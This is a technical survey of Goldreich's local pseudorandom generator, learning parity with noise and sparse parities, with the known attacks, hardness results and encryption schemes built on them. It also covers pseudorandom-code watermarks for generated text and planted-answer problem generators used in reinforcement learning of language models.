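If two outputs of P₅ share the three inputs of their parity part and no others, adding them cancels the parities and leaves the sum of two products, which is 0 with probability 5/8. The sum of two truly random bits is 0 with probability 1/2. Such pairs start to appear at about n^(3/2) outputs, where n is the number of secret bits. With n = 10,000 and a million outputs, there are about three. At roughly the same number of outputs, an attacker can also recover the secret by treating the outputs as noisy 3-XOR equations with a noise rate of 25 percent.

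A predicate is k-resilient if its output has no correlation with the parity of any k or fewer inputs. P₅ has resilience 2. In *Algebraic Attacks against Random Local Functions and Their Countermeasures*, Applebaum and Lovett (2016) prove that if the resilience is below 2s − 1, some linear test detects the planting. A linear test adds a chosen set of outputs mod 2 and checks whether the sum is 0 more or less often than it would be for uniformly random bits.

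The majority vote of three bits does much worse than P₅, because it correlates with each of its inputs. Tan and Vasudevan point out that about √n outputs are enough for detection, since two of them are likely to share an input. That is too few outputs to determine the secret.

Applebaum showed that for every predicate with d inputs, an efficient algorithm recovers the secret from n^(⌊2d/3⌋/2) outputs, up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 5 this is n^(3/2), so no five-input predicate has a higher limit than P₅.

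### Turning the equations into linear ones

Parity has the highest possible resilience, d − 1, but Gaussian elimination breaks it with n + 1 outputs. For P₅, an attacker can replace every product x_i·x_j with a new variable, which makes all the equations linear. With 10,000 secret bits, this gives about 50 million variables, and any larger set of outputs must contain a group that always sums to zero. *Linear Programming Relaxations for Goldreich's Generators over Non-Binary Alphabets* (2014) notes that, in general, a predicate of degree e modulo 2 fails at about n^e/e! outputs.

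A predicate P can have high degree and still give an attacker linear equations. For example, if P is the OR of several parities, all of them must be 0 whenever P outputs 0. The rational degree, which takes this into account, is the smallest degree of a nonzero polynomial that vanishes on every input where P = 0, or on every input where P = 1.

In Applebaum and Lovett's definition, an algebraic attack starts from the equations for the outputs and repeatedly adds two equations or multiplies one by a variable. The definition includes Gröbner basis methods, which combine polynomial equations until they are simple enough to solve. If the rational degree is below s, an efficient algebraic attack can prove that typical uniformly random strings are not outputs of the generator. If it is above 8s + 1, all algebraic attacks take more than polynomial time.

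### Guessing some of the bits

In the six-bit example, guessing x₂, x₄ and x₅ makes all four equations linear. With the correct guess 0, 1, 0, the second equation becomes x₁ + 1 = 0 and the third becomes 1 + x₆ = 0. So x₁ and x₆ are both 1, and the first equation then gives x₃ = 1. When there are many more outputs than secret bits, wrong guesses nearly always lead to a contradiction.

For P₅ in general, guessing g bits makes about 2gm/n of the outputs linear. The attacker needs about n linear equations, so g must be about n²/(2m). At stretch 1.4, this is about 126 bits for a seed of 10,000 bits, far too many to try every guess. For a seed of 1,000 bits, it is about 32 bits, and trying all 2³² guesses is feasible.

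In 2018, Couteau, Dupin and colleagues developed a subexponential attack based on guessing and examined how well Gröbner basis methods work at realistic sizes. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) greatly improves on their attack by choosing guesses that determine as many other bits as possible. These attacks narrow the range of safe stretches and make P₅ much less attractive with short seeds. Ünal later gave subexponential attacks on local generators of polynomial stretch in general and proved unconditionally that they detect the planting.

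Guessing also defeats some predicates in polynomial time. To reach a higher stretch than P₅ allows, researchers, including Applebaum, had proposed adding the parity of k bits to the product of ℓ others, with k and ℓ large enough to make both the resilience and the degree high. But the product is 0 whenever one of its factors is 0. Applebaum and Lovett look only at the outputs whose product contains x₁. Once m is well above n², there are more than n of these outputs, so the parities of some group of them cancel. The outputs in that group sum to 0 whenever x₁ = 0, which is half the time, so their sum is detectably biased.

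| Predicate | Resilience | Degree | Outputs at which a known attack detects the planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three bits | 0 | 2 | about √n |
| Parity of d bits | d − 1 | 1 | n + 1 |
| P₅ | 2 | 2 | about n^(3/2) |
| Parity of k bits plus product of ℓ bits, k and ℓ large | k − 1 | ℓ | about n² |

Applebaum and Lovett suggest replacing the product with a majority vote, whose degree stays high even after an attacker fixes several inputs. They prove that the resulting predicate, XOR-MAJ, resists linear and algebraic attacks at stretch s if the parity has at least 5s inputs and the majority has more than 36s. To meet these conditions for s = 2, each output bit would depend on at least 83 secret bits.

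Predicates better than XOR-MAJ may exist. Dupin, Méaux and Rossi (2021), in *On the Algebraic Immunity*, study the trade-off between resilience and algebraic immunity (another name for rational degree). Tan and Vasudevan report that Dupin, Méaux and Rossi showed that XOR-MAJ does not achieve the best combination they believe possible, and found predicates with up to 12 inputs that do. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, attack a family of predicates that add a parity to a threshold function such as majority.

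### Why the groups must spread out

A good predicate is of little use if the groups overlap too regularly. Goldreich considers an attacker who goes through the outputs one at a time and lists all partial secrets that fit the outputs so far. After i outputs that involve u different variables, the list has on average at least 2^(u−i) entries. If the groups are runs such as bits 1 to 10, bits 2 to 11 and so on, each output after the first adds only one new variable, so u − i never exceeds 9 and the attack is fast.

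To prevent this, the hypergraph should be expanding, meaning that every small collection of groups covers many different variables. Goldreich calculates that for 256 random groups of ten bits, chosen from 256 bits, u − i reaches at least 77 regardless of the order in which the attacker takes the outputs, except with probability at most 2^(−81).

Resilience also requires expansion to have its full effect. In a sufficiently expanding hypergraph, every small collection of outputs contains one that shares at most k inputs with the others. If P is k-resilient, this output is uniformly random even when those shared inputs are known, so the sum of the collection is uniformly random too. Linear tests that add up many outputs require a separate argument based on the predicate's degree.

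Some expanding hypergraphs are still insecure. Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell constructed examples in which a very simple circuit computes the members of each group, and attackers can exploit this. Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, found a similar failure for noisy parities. The groups in their construction have nearly the best possible expansion, but the equations form a Reed–Muller code, and a decoder detects the secret even at a noise rate of one third. The running time is polynomial in the number of equations, which is quasi-polynomial in the number of variables. Błasiok and colleagues see no immediate consequences for encryption schemes that use random hypergraphs.

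### The stretch that current proofs support

Mossel, Shpilka and Trevisan (2003) first recognised the importance of resilience and degree. They combined P₅ with a specially designed hypergraph and proved that linear tests cannot distinguish the resulting generator's output from random bits. For generators with more inputs per output, they reached a stretch of order √d.

For random hypergraphs, Applebaum, Bogdanov and Rosen (2012) proved that linear tests fail up to stretch 1.25 whenever the resilience and degree are both at least 2. O'Donnell and Witmer (2014), in *Goldreich's PRG*, raised this to 1.5 for P₅, the stretch at which the correlation attack starts to work. They also ruled out attacks by a wide class of semidefinite programs, including sum-of-squares, even with subexponential running time. Applebaum and Lovett's theorem on linear tests covers every stretch s with a number of inputs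 d proportional to s, whereas Mossel and colleagues' construction needed d to grow like s².

Restricting the attacker's memory also allows an unconditional proof. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) considers attackers who read the outputs once, in order, and store at most n^ε bits, for some ε below 1. These attackers cannot detect the planting if the predicate has a large enough constant resilience, even when the output is polynomially longer than the seed.

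General-purpose solvers also do poorly. *Goldreich's One-Way Function Candidate* reports experiments in which the running time of the SAT solver MiniSat on P₅ with a random graph grew exponentially with the number of secret bits.

### From hard to invert to hard to detect

Goldreich conjectured only that his function is hard to invert, which is a recovery problem. Pseudorandomness concerns detection, which could be easier. Tan and Vasudevan prove that for any predicate with a constant number of inputs, a detector can be turned into an inverter if the inverter gets more outputs than the detector. Earlier reductions of this kind required a predicate with an input, like x₁ in P₅, that always changes the output when flipped.

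Their inverter uses the detector to test whether two secret bits, say x₁ and x₂, are equal. Wherever index 1 or 2 appears in a group, the inverter replaces it with 1 or 2, chosen uniformly at random. If the bits are equal, the outputs still fit the new groups exactly. Otherwise, some outputs no longer fit, and the instance looks slightly more like one from the null distribution.

A single change of this kind has little effect and might not alter the detector's results. But about n log n such changes, each for a random pair of indices, would make the groups practically independent of the outputs. The detector's results must change somewhere along this sequence, so the inverter makes a random number of changes before testing x₁ and x₂. On average, the test has about 1/(n log n) of the detector's full advantage. Repeating it with fresh outputs from the same secret makes the answer reliable.

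If the detector has advantage ε, the inverter needs about n²/ε² times as many outputs as the detector, ignoring logarithms. This is too many for P₅, whose secret is already easy to find from n^(3/2) outputs. At any stretch above 1, the inverter needs more than n³ outputs, so by Applebaum's bound the theorem can only be useful for predicates with at least 11 inputs.

Choosing the groups at random also leaves a small flaw in the generator. Two groups coincide with probability equal to some power of 1/n, and their outputs are then always equal, which gives an attacker at least that much advantage. Applebaum and Kachlon (2019) showed how to remove this flaw by processing the outputs further, though each output bit then depends on more inputs.

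### Public-key encryption from planted loops

In the six-bit example, the parity parts of the four equations form an even cover in which every variable occurs exactly twice. In *Public-Key Encryption, Local Pseudorandom Generators, and the Low-Degree Method*, Bogdanov, Kothari and Rosen (2023) call such a cover a hyperloop. Adding the outputs of its equations cancels the parity parts and leaves only the products. If four products involve eight different variables, their sum is 0 with probability 17/32, or about 53 percent.

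This small bias is enough for encryption. The receiver publishes a random hypergraph with many copies of one hyperloop planted in it and keeps their locations secret. To send a 0, the sender draws a fresh random string and transmits its outputs under P₅, and to send a 1, the sender transmits coin tosses. The receiver adds up the received bits on each hyperloop and counts how many sums are 0.

With 1,000 hyperloops of four outputs each, the receiver expects about 531 zero sums for a 0 and 500 for a 1, with a standard deviation of about 16. A cutoff halfway between these numbers gives the right answer about 84 percent of the time, and standard methods can reduce the error. But an attacker could easily find hyperloops this small. In the actual scheme, their size grows in proportion to log n. Finding one by exhaustive search then takes quasi-polynomial time, whereas cryptographers usually hope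 that attacks take exponential time.

The scheme's security analysis assumes that the planted hypergraph looks random, and that the outputs of P₅ look like coin tosses when the hypergraph is truly random. For m = n^(1.5−δ) outputs, the best known attack on the second assumption searches for hyperloops that occur by chance. Their size is about n^(2δ), so the search takes m^(n^(2δ)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

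Bogdanov and colleagues support both assumptions with low-degree bounds, which also influenced the design. If the receiver planted many different random hyperloops instead of copies of a carefully chosen one, the hypergraph would contain too many small, dense clusters, and counting them would reveal the planting. The two bounds do not simply combine to cover the whole scheme, so Bogdanov and colleagues prove a weaker security statement for the combination. They treat the low-degree method as a design guide and a sanity check, a cautious position given the later counterexamples to Hopkins's conjecture.

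The scheme combines two proposals by Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson (2010). The first plants a single hyperloop of about n^(2δ) outputs, which no algorithm can reliably detect, even with unlimited computation, and replaces the product with rare random errors. The second plants a small group of outputs that together depend on fewer variables than the group has outputs. For example, if 12 outputs depend on 10 secret bits, at most 1,024 of the 4,096 possible output patterns can occur. The receiver decrypts by checking whether the outputs in the group form one of these patterns.

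### Program obfuscation

Local generators are also used in program obfuscation, which aims to hide how a program works without changing its behaviour. Indistinguishability obfuscation requires that, if two programs have the same size and always produce the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) constructed such an obfuscator from a few assumptions. One is that a local pseudorandom generator with stretch above 1 exists, and Goldreich's is the leading candidate. The others concern noisy linear equations and algebraic operations on elliptic curves called pairings.

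The construction needs locality because it works only with polynomials of constant degree, and an output bit that depends on d secret bits is a polynomial of degree at most d. Any stretch above 1 is enough, so P₅ can be used well below its limit of 1.5. The generator must resist attacks that run in time 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0. The guessing and hyperloop attacks on P₅ do not rule this out, because they also take time of this form at any fixed stretch between 1 and 1.5.

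## Learning parity with noise and sparse parities

Goldreich's generator disguises each parity with a product of secret bits, whereas learning parity with noise (LPN) uses independent random errors and much longer equations. The secret is a string s of n bits. For each sample, the solver sees a uniformly random n-bit string a and a label a·s + e, where a·s is the sum modulo 2 of the bits of s at the positions where a has a 1, and e is an error bit that equals 1 with probability η. If s = 1011 and a = 1101, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the label is 0, or 1 if noise flips it. Under the null distribution, the labels are independent, uniformly random bits.

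LPN is noisy XOR in which each equation involves about half of the variables. It is also the problem of decoding a random linear code, because the correct labels form a codeword that the noise corrupts.

A detector for LPN can be turned into a recovery algorithm. To test the guess that the first secret bit is g, the solver tosses a coin for each sample and, on heads, flips the first bit of a and adds g to the label. If the guess is right, the result is another valid sample. If it is wrong, each heads also flips the label's noise bit, which makes the labels uniformly random. The detector can distinguish these cases, so n such tests, one per bit, recover the secret.

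### The cost of noise

A few hundred samples determine a 100-bit secret at a noise rate of 10 percent, but exhaustive search would have to try 2^100 secrets. Without noise, Gaussian elimination recovers the secret from about 100 samples. With noise, the solver can pick 100 linearly independent samples, solve them as if their labels were correct, and test the answer on other samples. The right secret agrees with about 90 percent of the labels and a wrong one with about half.

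This works only if all 100 labels are correct, which has probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the solver needs about 38,000 attempts. At a noise rate of 25 percent, the probability falls to about 3 in 10^13, and the solver needs about three trillion attempts. In general, the method takes about e^(ηn) time when η is small. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, report that no faster method is known for noise rates well below 1/log n.

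At higher noise rates, it helps to add samples together. If (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are samples, then a₁ + a₂ with the label b₁ + b₂ is a sample for the same secret. Its label is correct if both labels are correct or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − η)² + η² = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)²/2.

Adding two samples with noise rate η lowers the bias from 1 − 2η to (1 − 2η)², which at 10 percent noise is a drop from 0.8 to 0.64. A sum of t samples has bias (1 − 2η)^t. Gaussian elimination typically adds about 50 of the 100 samples to isolate one secret bit, which leaves a bias of about 0.00001. A better method would isolate the bit with far fewer additions.

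### Cancelling whole blocks

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, achieve this by cancelling many bits at once. For a 100-bit secret and 25 percent noise, we can divide each string into four blocks of 25 bits:

1. Draw 4 · 2^25 samples, about 134 million, and group them by their last block.
2. In each group, add one sample to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining string is now zero. There are at most 2^25 groups, so this step discards at most 34 million samples.
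3. Do the same with the third block, then the second. At least 34 million samples remain, each the sum of eight original ones, and only their first blocks can contain 1s.
4. Look for the string 1000…0. It appears with probability about 63 percent, and its label is the first secret bit plus noise. The bias is 0.5^8, so the label is right about 50.2 percent of the time.
5. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote. A few hundred thousand votes make the answer reliable.

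Shifting the positions gives the other bits. The whole procedure uses on the order of 10^14 samples. Repeated elimination would need far more computation at this noise rate, but only a few hundred samples.

For general n, Blum and colleagues use (log₂ n)/2 blocks. Each final sample is a sum of only about √n/2 original ones, and the running time depends mainly on the number of possible values of a block, 2^(2n/log₂ n). At any constant noise rate, the running time and number of samples are both 2^O(n/log n).

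Much shorter sums usually exist, but the block method doesn't find them. According to Blum and colleagues, an efficient way to find nearly the shortest sum that equals a given string would reduce the time to 2^O(√n). In 2024, *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* still listed any improvement on the exponent n/log n as an open problem.

In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of samples to n^(1+ε), for any ε > 0, but increased the running time to 2^O(n/log log n). His algorithm creates new samples by adding random groups of the given ones. Each group needs about n/log n members, because the sums look like fresh random strings only if there are more than 2^n possible groups. The labels of these new samples are already very noisy, so the algorithm can do fewer rounds of cancellation and has to use larger blocks. *On Public Key Encryption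 from Noisy Codewords* obtains the same bound by combining a general attack on a class of encryption schemes with the security proof of one of them.

### Secrets with few ones

LPN has two sparse variants with similar names. In the sparse parity problem, the secret has only k ones, and the strings a are still uniformly random. In sparse LPN, each string a has only k ones, and the secret is arbitrary.

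For sparse parities, exhaustive search tries about n^k secrets, and O(k log n) samples are enough to identify the right one at a constant noise rate η. Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* reduces the time to below n^(0.8k). The running times of earlier algorithms approached n^k as η approached 1/2, while noise multiplies the running time of Valiant's algorithm only by a factor polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η).

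The case k = 2 amounts to finding a correlated pair of positions. Among samples with label 0, the two secret positions agree more than half the time, while any other two agree half the time. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. Valiant instead writes the bits as +1 and −1, divides the n columns into random groups, and adds up the columns in each group. The groups that contain the two secret positions remain slightly correlated. Fast matrix multiplication compares all the groups at once, and the whole search takes about n^1.62 steps.

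For k = 3, the bits at any two secret positions look independent even when we know the label, because the third secret bit is uniformly random. Valiant biases the bits by keeping only samples with slightly more +1s than −1s, so that each bit is +1 with probability 1/2 + α. When the label is correct, the product of any two secret bits equals the third up to a known sign, so it has a bias of order α. The product of any other pair has a bias of order α². With α = 1/√n, slightly more than n samples are enough to detect the difference, and one matrix multiplication tests every pair in about n^2.37 steps.

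Secrets with larger k reduce to the k = 3 case if we replace the n bits by the parities of all groups of k/3 bits. This gives about n^(k/3) columns, and the algorithm takes about n^(0.79k) time in total. The improvement is mostly theoretical, because the fastest matrix multiplication methods have large overheads. Valiant asks whether any algorithm would significantly beat exhaustive search in practice at finding one weakly correlated pair among 100,000 vectors.

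At low noise, Chen and colleagues use a simpler method. They pick k/η positions at random, assume that these contain all the ones of the secret, and solve for the secret's values there by elimination. With n = 10,000, k = 10 and a noise rate of 1 percent, they pick 1,000 positions. The assumption holds with probability about 10^(−10), and 1,000 samples are free of errors with probability about 0.00004, so the method needs about 2 · 10^14 attempts, compared with about 3 · 10^33 possible secrets.

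A faster algorithm for learning sparse parities would have wide consequences in learning theory, because learning an arbitrary function of k unknown bits reduces to this problem, as does learning certain logical formulas from random examples. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any k that grows with n, however slowly.

### Equations with few variables

Sparse LPN is the same problem as noisy k-XOR. It can be solved in polynomial time with about n^(k/2) samples, whereas extra samples are not known to make ordinary LPN solvable in polynomial time.

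Chen and colleagues also use random subsets of the variables. In 3-XOR with n = 10,000 variables and n^1.4 equations (about 400,000), a random set of n^0.8 variables (about 1,600) contains all three variables of roughly one equation in 250. This leaves about 1,600 equations in 1,600 unknowns. At a noise rate of η = n^(−0.8), these equations are all correct with probability about 37 percent, so a few attempts, with slightly more equations to avoid dependencies, recover this part of the secret. Recovering the full secret takes polynomial time at this noise rate and about exp(η·n^0.8) time at higher ones. Ordinary elimination takes exp(ηn) time because it has to use all n variables at once.

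### Why averages don't reveal a parity

The earliest formal evidence that parities are hard to learn comes from the statistical query model. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting* credits Kearns with proving that learning parities takes exponential time in this model. It also notes that almost every other efficiently learnable class of functions can be learned efficiently with statistical queries.

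Averages reveal little about the secret because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they behave like the perpendicular axes χ_S in the low-degree method. Suppose a query measures how strongly the labels correlate with some test h(a) whose values are ±1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of h's correlations with all 2^n parities sum to 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation above τ. For every other secret, zero is a correct answer within tolerance τ. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, one query can therefore rule out at most a million of the roughly 10^30 secrets. The same count applies to k-sparse parities, of which there are about n^k/k!, and explains why averages do little better than exhaustive search for them.

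The block method is not subject to this bound because it matches individual samples. Blum and colleagues used it to show that parities involving only the first log n · log log n bits can be learned efficiently with noise but not by statistical queries, the first example of such a problem. They also proved that averages over random groups of up to about log n samples give statistical queries essentially no extra power. A random group almost never sums to 1000…0, so these averages contain hardly any information, while the block method searches for the rare groups that have this sum.

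The bound is weak evidence that noise makes the problem hard, because it also holds for noise-free parities, which are easy. Stronger evidence is that cryptographers have relied on LPN since the 1990s and nobody has improved the exponent of the block method. This record is less reassuring at low noise rates, where repeated elimination is much faster. At a rate of log² n/n, which some schemes use, it takes only quasi-polynomial time.

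### Reductions from the worst case

Lattice problems have worst-case to average-case reductions, and cryptographers have long wanted the same for LPN. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing*, by Brakerski, Lyubashevsky and colleagues, gave the first such reduction for LPN. It starts from the nearest codeword problem, in which the solver is given an arbitrary linear code and must remove the errors from a corrupted codeword.

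The reduction adds up d random columns of the code's generator matrix to get a string a, and adds up the same d positions of the corrupted codeword to get its label. If every nonzero codeword has about as many ones as zeros, a is almost uniformly random for large enough d, so the result is an LPN sample. But the errors in the d positions also add up. If a fraction w of the codeword's positions is wrong, the bias of the label is (1 − 2w)^d. Since d has to be of order n/log n, the reduction works only for w up to about log² n/n, and even then the LPN noise rate is 1/2 − 1/poly(n).

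At such a low error rate, repeated elimination solves the worst-case problem in quasi-polynomial time. Brakerski and colleagues also show that this problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. Their reduction therefore proves that very noisy LPN is at least as hard as a mildly hard worst-case problem. This guarantee is too weak for public-key encryption.

*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reaches noise rates of n^(−α) for any constant α < 1, but it needs a new assumption about a worst-case code. The assumption is that it is hard to decode the code from random noise and hard to distinguish noisy codewords of its dual (the strings that have an even overlap with every codeword) from random strings. Researchers have had little time to try to break this assumption.

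Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, build on Hirahara and Shimizu's techniques to convert an algorithm that solves a small fraction ε of LPN instances into one that solves a fraction 1 − δ. The new algorithm works for shorter secrets and lower noise rates, both reduced by a factor of order log(1/ε)/δ. They prove the same for sparse LPN. So if the problem with shorter secrets and lower noise is hard on even a modest share of instances, the original problem is hard on nearly all.

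### Expansion is not enough

Researchers have often explained the hardness of sparse equations by expansion. In a good expander, every small group of equations contains a variable that occurs only once, so the variables cannot all cancel when the equations are added. This makes low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares fail, and it led to the conjecture that noisy k-XOR is hard on every sufficiently expanding hypergraph.

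Błasiok and colleagues refuted a strong form of this conjecture with the Reed–Muller construction described in the section on Goldreich's generator. They label each equation with a different string of m bits. Each variable has at most d linear conditions and occurs in exactly those equations whose labels satisfy all of them. This pattern is a product of at most d linear functions of the label, so it is a polynomial of degree at most d. Adding the polynomials for the variables that equal 1 gives another polynomial of degree at most d, and its values at all 2^m labels are the noise-free right-hand sides. These right-hand sides therefore form a Reed–Muller codeword, which is why the decoder works.

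The proven result needs a quasi-polynomial number of equations. If Reed–Muller codes can recover from random erasures as well as experts expect, a polynomial number is enough, but only at noise rates of N^(−c), where N is the number of variables. In both cases, the number of variables in each equation grows like a power of log N.

The counterexample disproves the assumption that expansion alone guarantees hardness, a version of which Michael Alekhnovich suggested in 2003. It does not disprove the assumptions that noisy k-XOR is hard on random hypergraphs and that LPN is hard. A public-key scheme proposed by Ghosal, Hair and colleagues in 2025 falls between these cases, because it uses a structured expander built from a random graph. The counterexample doesn't cover that expander or the larger number system the scheme uses, but it weakens the general argument for trusting such schemes.

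### Encryption and watermarks

Alekhnovich's encryption scheme uses LPN with few errors. The receiver generates N samples and publishes their strings and noisy labels, but keeps the list of errors secret. To send a 0, the sender picks a random N-bit string z that shares an even number of 1s with the list of labels and with each of the n lists formed by taking one bit position across the samples. The sender then flips a few random bits of z and transmits the result. To send a 1, the sender transmits N random bits.

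The receiver checks whether the received string has an even overlap with the error list e. Since e is a sum of the published lists, z has an even overlap with it, and only the flipped bits can make the overlap odd. With N = 1,000,000 and 100 errors on each side, the flipped bits overlap with e in about 1 message in 100, so a 0 gives an even overlap about 99 percent of the time, while a 1 does so only half the time. With 1,000 errors on each side, a 0 gives an even overlap only about 57 percent of the time. The scheme therefore needs a noise rate of about 1/√N or less, which limits its security. If n and N are comparable, repeated elimination takes about exp(√n) steps, so reaching 2^128 steps requires n of about 7,900.

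Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in 2024, using a similar idea to watermark the output of generative models. The key holder plants secret parity checks, each on a small group of positions, in an otherwise random linear code. A noisy codeword then looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can detect the watermark by counting how many checks are even. If each check involves 10 positions and 10 percent of the bits are wrong, about 55 percent of the checks are even, compared with 50 percent for ordinary text. A thousand checks are enough to detect the difference.

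A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word. To watermark the text, the operator derives these numbers from a codeword, which correlates the text with the codeword without noticeably changing the text's distribution. Christ and Gunn's security proof assumes either that solving LPN takes subexponential time, or a weaker assumption about LPN together with one about planted parity checks. Later in 2024, Gunn, Zhao and Song applied the codes to image generators, using a codeword to set the signs of the initial noise. Golowich and Moitra constructed codes that also survive insertions and deletions, which defeat the basic scheme because they shift all later positions.

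### Parities and gradient descent

Sparse parities are also a test of what neural networks can learn. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights using an average over a batch of samples. When the batches are large or the gradients imprecise, this is close to a statistical query algorithm, and the bound for parities suggests that training requires about n^k computation.

In 2022, Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that standard networks come close to this limit, learning k-sparse parities in n^O(k) steps. The networks' accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, then rose suddenly. The weights on the k relevant inputs had been growing all along, because the initial gradient is slightly different for these inputs. In 2024, Kou and colleagues proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients matches the statistical query bound, with batches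 of about n^(k−1) samples.

The limit on gradient descent depends on whether it averages gradients over many samples. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on single samples can imitate any efficient algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, though only with a network built for that purpose. Extra information in the training data can also remove the difficulty. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that a small transformer learns a k-sparse parity in very few steps if the training data include intermediate results, each the parity of two earlier values. Learning each intermediate result then means finding one pair among only about n², and the parity of the right pair correlates clearly with that result.

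## Generating tasks with a planted answer for AI systems

Researchers can grade a network that learns sparse parities because they chose the secret themselves. Developers of language models use planted instances for the same reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This requires many problems that a program can grade. A generator that starts from the answer can produce them easily because it doesn't have to solve them. It can also produce new instances on demand, so the model cannot have memorized their answers, and make them larger or noisier as the model improves.

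Engineers had already used planted solutions to test quantum annealers and other optimization hardware. These machines search for the lowest-energy state of a system of interacting spins, but for large systems a tester often cannot tell whether the state a machine returns is the lowest. A generator can avoid this difficulty by building the system from small groups of interactions, each of which has its lowest energy at the planted state, so that the planted state also has the lowest total energy.

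### Three ways to set a reward

A grading program needs something to compare an attempt against, which can be a planted answer, an answer a solver computed beforehand, or the model's other attempts.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 environments, each of which pairs a problem generator with a grader. In the integration task, the planted answer is a random function. The generator differentiates it and shows the model only the derivative. Differentiating is mechanical, but a function chosen at random may have no closed-form integral. The grader differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative.

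The sorting task has no planted answer. The generator draws a random list, and a sorting program computes the correct order. The task is still useful for training because the grader can use a program, while the model must sort the list without one. But this approach only works for problems that some program can solve.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) train models on 12 optimization contests from the programming site AtCoder without using known answers. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the grader runs them all on the same ten test cases. On each test case, the best program gets a reward of 1, invalid programs get −1, and the rest get between −0.5 and 0.5 according to rank. Two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, gained an average of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points respectively on coding tests that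 had exact answers and were not used in training. Using raw contest scores as rewards instead gave no consistent gain on those tests. The ranking only compares programs with each other, so it doesn't measure how far the best one is from the optimum.

*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) mixes these approaches in ten NP-hard tasks. It hides a solution in the clique, colouring and independent set tasks (an independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them). In all ten tasks, a heuristic solver, which is fast but may miss the best answer, provides a reference value. A valid answer earns the ratio of its quality to the reference, so a model that finds a clique of six vertices when the solver finds one of eight gets 0.75. An invalid answer gets −1.5. The model also gains or loses one point for the format of its answer.

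| Task | What the generator does | Reference answer | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration (RLVE) | Differentiates a random function | Planted | Any function with the given derivative |
| Sudoku (RLVE) | Blanks out cells of a completed grid | Planted | Any completion that obeys the rules |
| Hamiltonian path (RLVE) | Hides a route through all vertices among random edges | Planted | Any route that visits every vertex once |
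| Sorting (RLVE) | Draws a random list | From a sorting program | The sorted list |
| Polynomial minimum (RLVE) | Draws a random polynomial | From a formula or numerical solver | A point where the polynomial is lowest |
| Clique, independent set, colouring (NP-Engine) | Hides a solution among random edges | Planted, plus a heuristic solver's value | A solution as good as the solver's |
| The other seven NP-Engine tasks, such as shortest tours | Draws instances of a chosen size | From a heuristic solver | A solution as good as the solver's |
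| AtCoder contests | Draws test cases | None | The best program of the 16 |

### Setting the difficulty

A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because all attempts get the same reward. RLVE therefore gives every environment its own difficulty scale. The Hamiltonian path task, for example, starts with three vertices and adds one per level. The environment opens the next level once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest open level and got 90 percent of them right. It draws problems from the four highest open levels.

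Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication. With a narrow, easy range, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped learning. With a very wide range, only a small share of the problems were at a useful difficulty. No single range suits all tasks. When they trained four models on 256 environments at once, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment and the model.

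NP-Engine has three fixed training levels, defined mainly by size, and a larger one for testing. In the shortest-tour task, the model trains on 10 to 45 cities and is tested on 45 to 55. In another task, the model must split a graph into two equal halves with as little edge weight between them as possible. The harder instances contain "traitor" vertices that make a wrong split look good, much as Jia and colleagues' deceptive formulas lead local search away from the planted assignment.

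Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, describe the same ten tasks and report the same main scores, so their paper is not an independent replication. They add that they build every instance from a known valid solution and set the difficulty levels by testing a baseline model, aiming for it to solve 70 to 90 percent of the easy instances and 10 to 40 percent of the hard ones.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

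After training on the ten NP-Engine tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, was much better at satisfying constraints than at optimizing. Its share of valid answers rose from 29.6 to 93.1 percent, slightly above the 91.5 percent of OpenAI's much stronger o3 model. But the quality of its answers, measured against the heuristic solver with invalid answers counted as zero, rose only from 14.6 to 46.6 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for o3. In a separate experiment on shortest tours alone, the trained model's tours were all valid but scored only 29 percent, which means they were typically more than three times as long as the solver's.

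On five benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, the model's average score rose from 50.4 to 53.6. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was in following instructions, which Li and colleagues attribute to their reward design. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, rose by 4.1 points, or about eight questions. The *Forge* experiments also included a model trained only on mathematics problems, which did about as well, averaging 53.9. Training on both kinds of data gave an average of 54.2.

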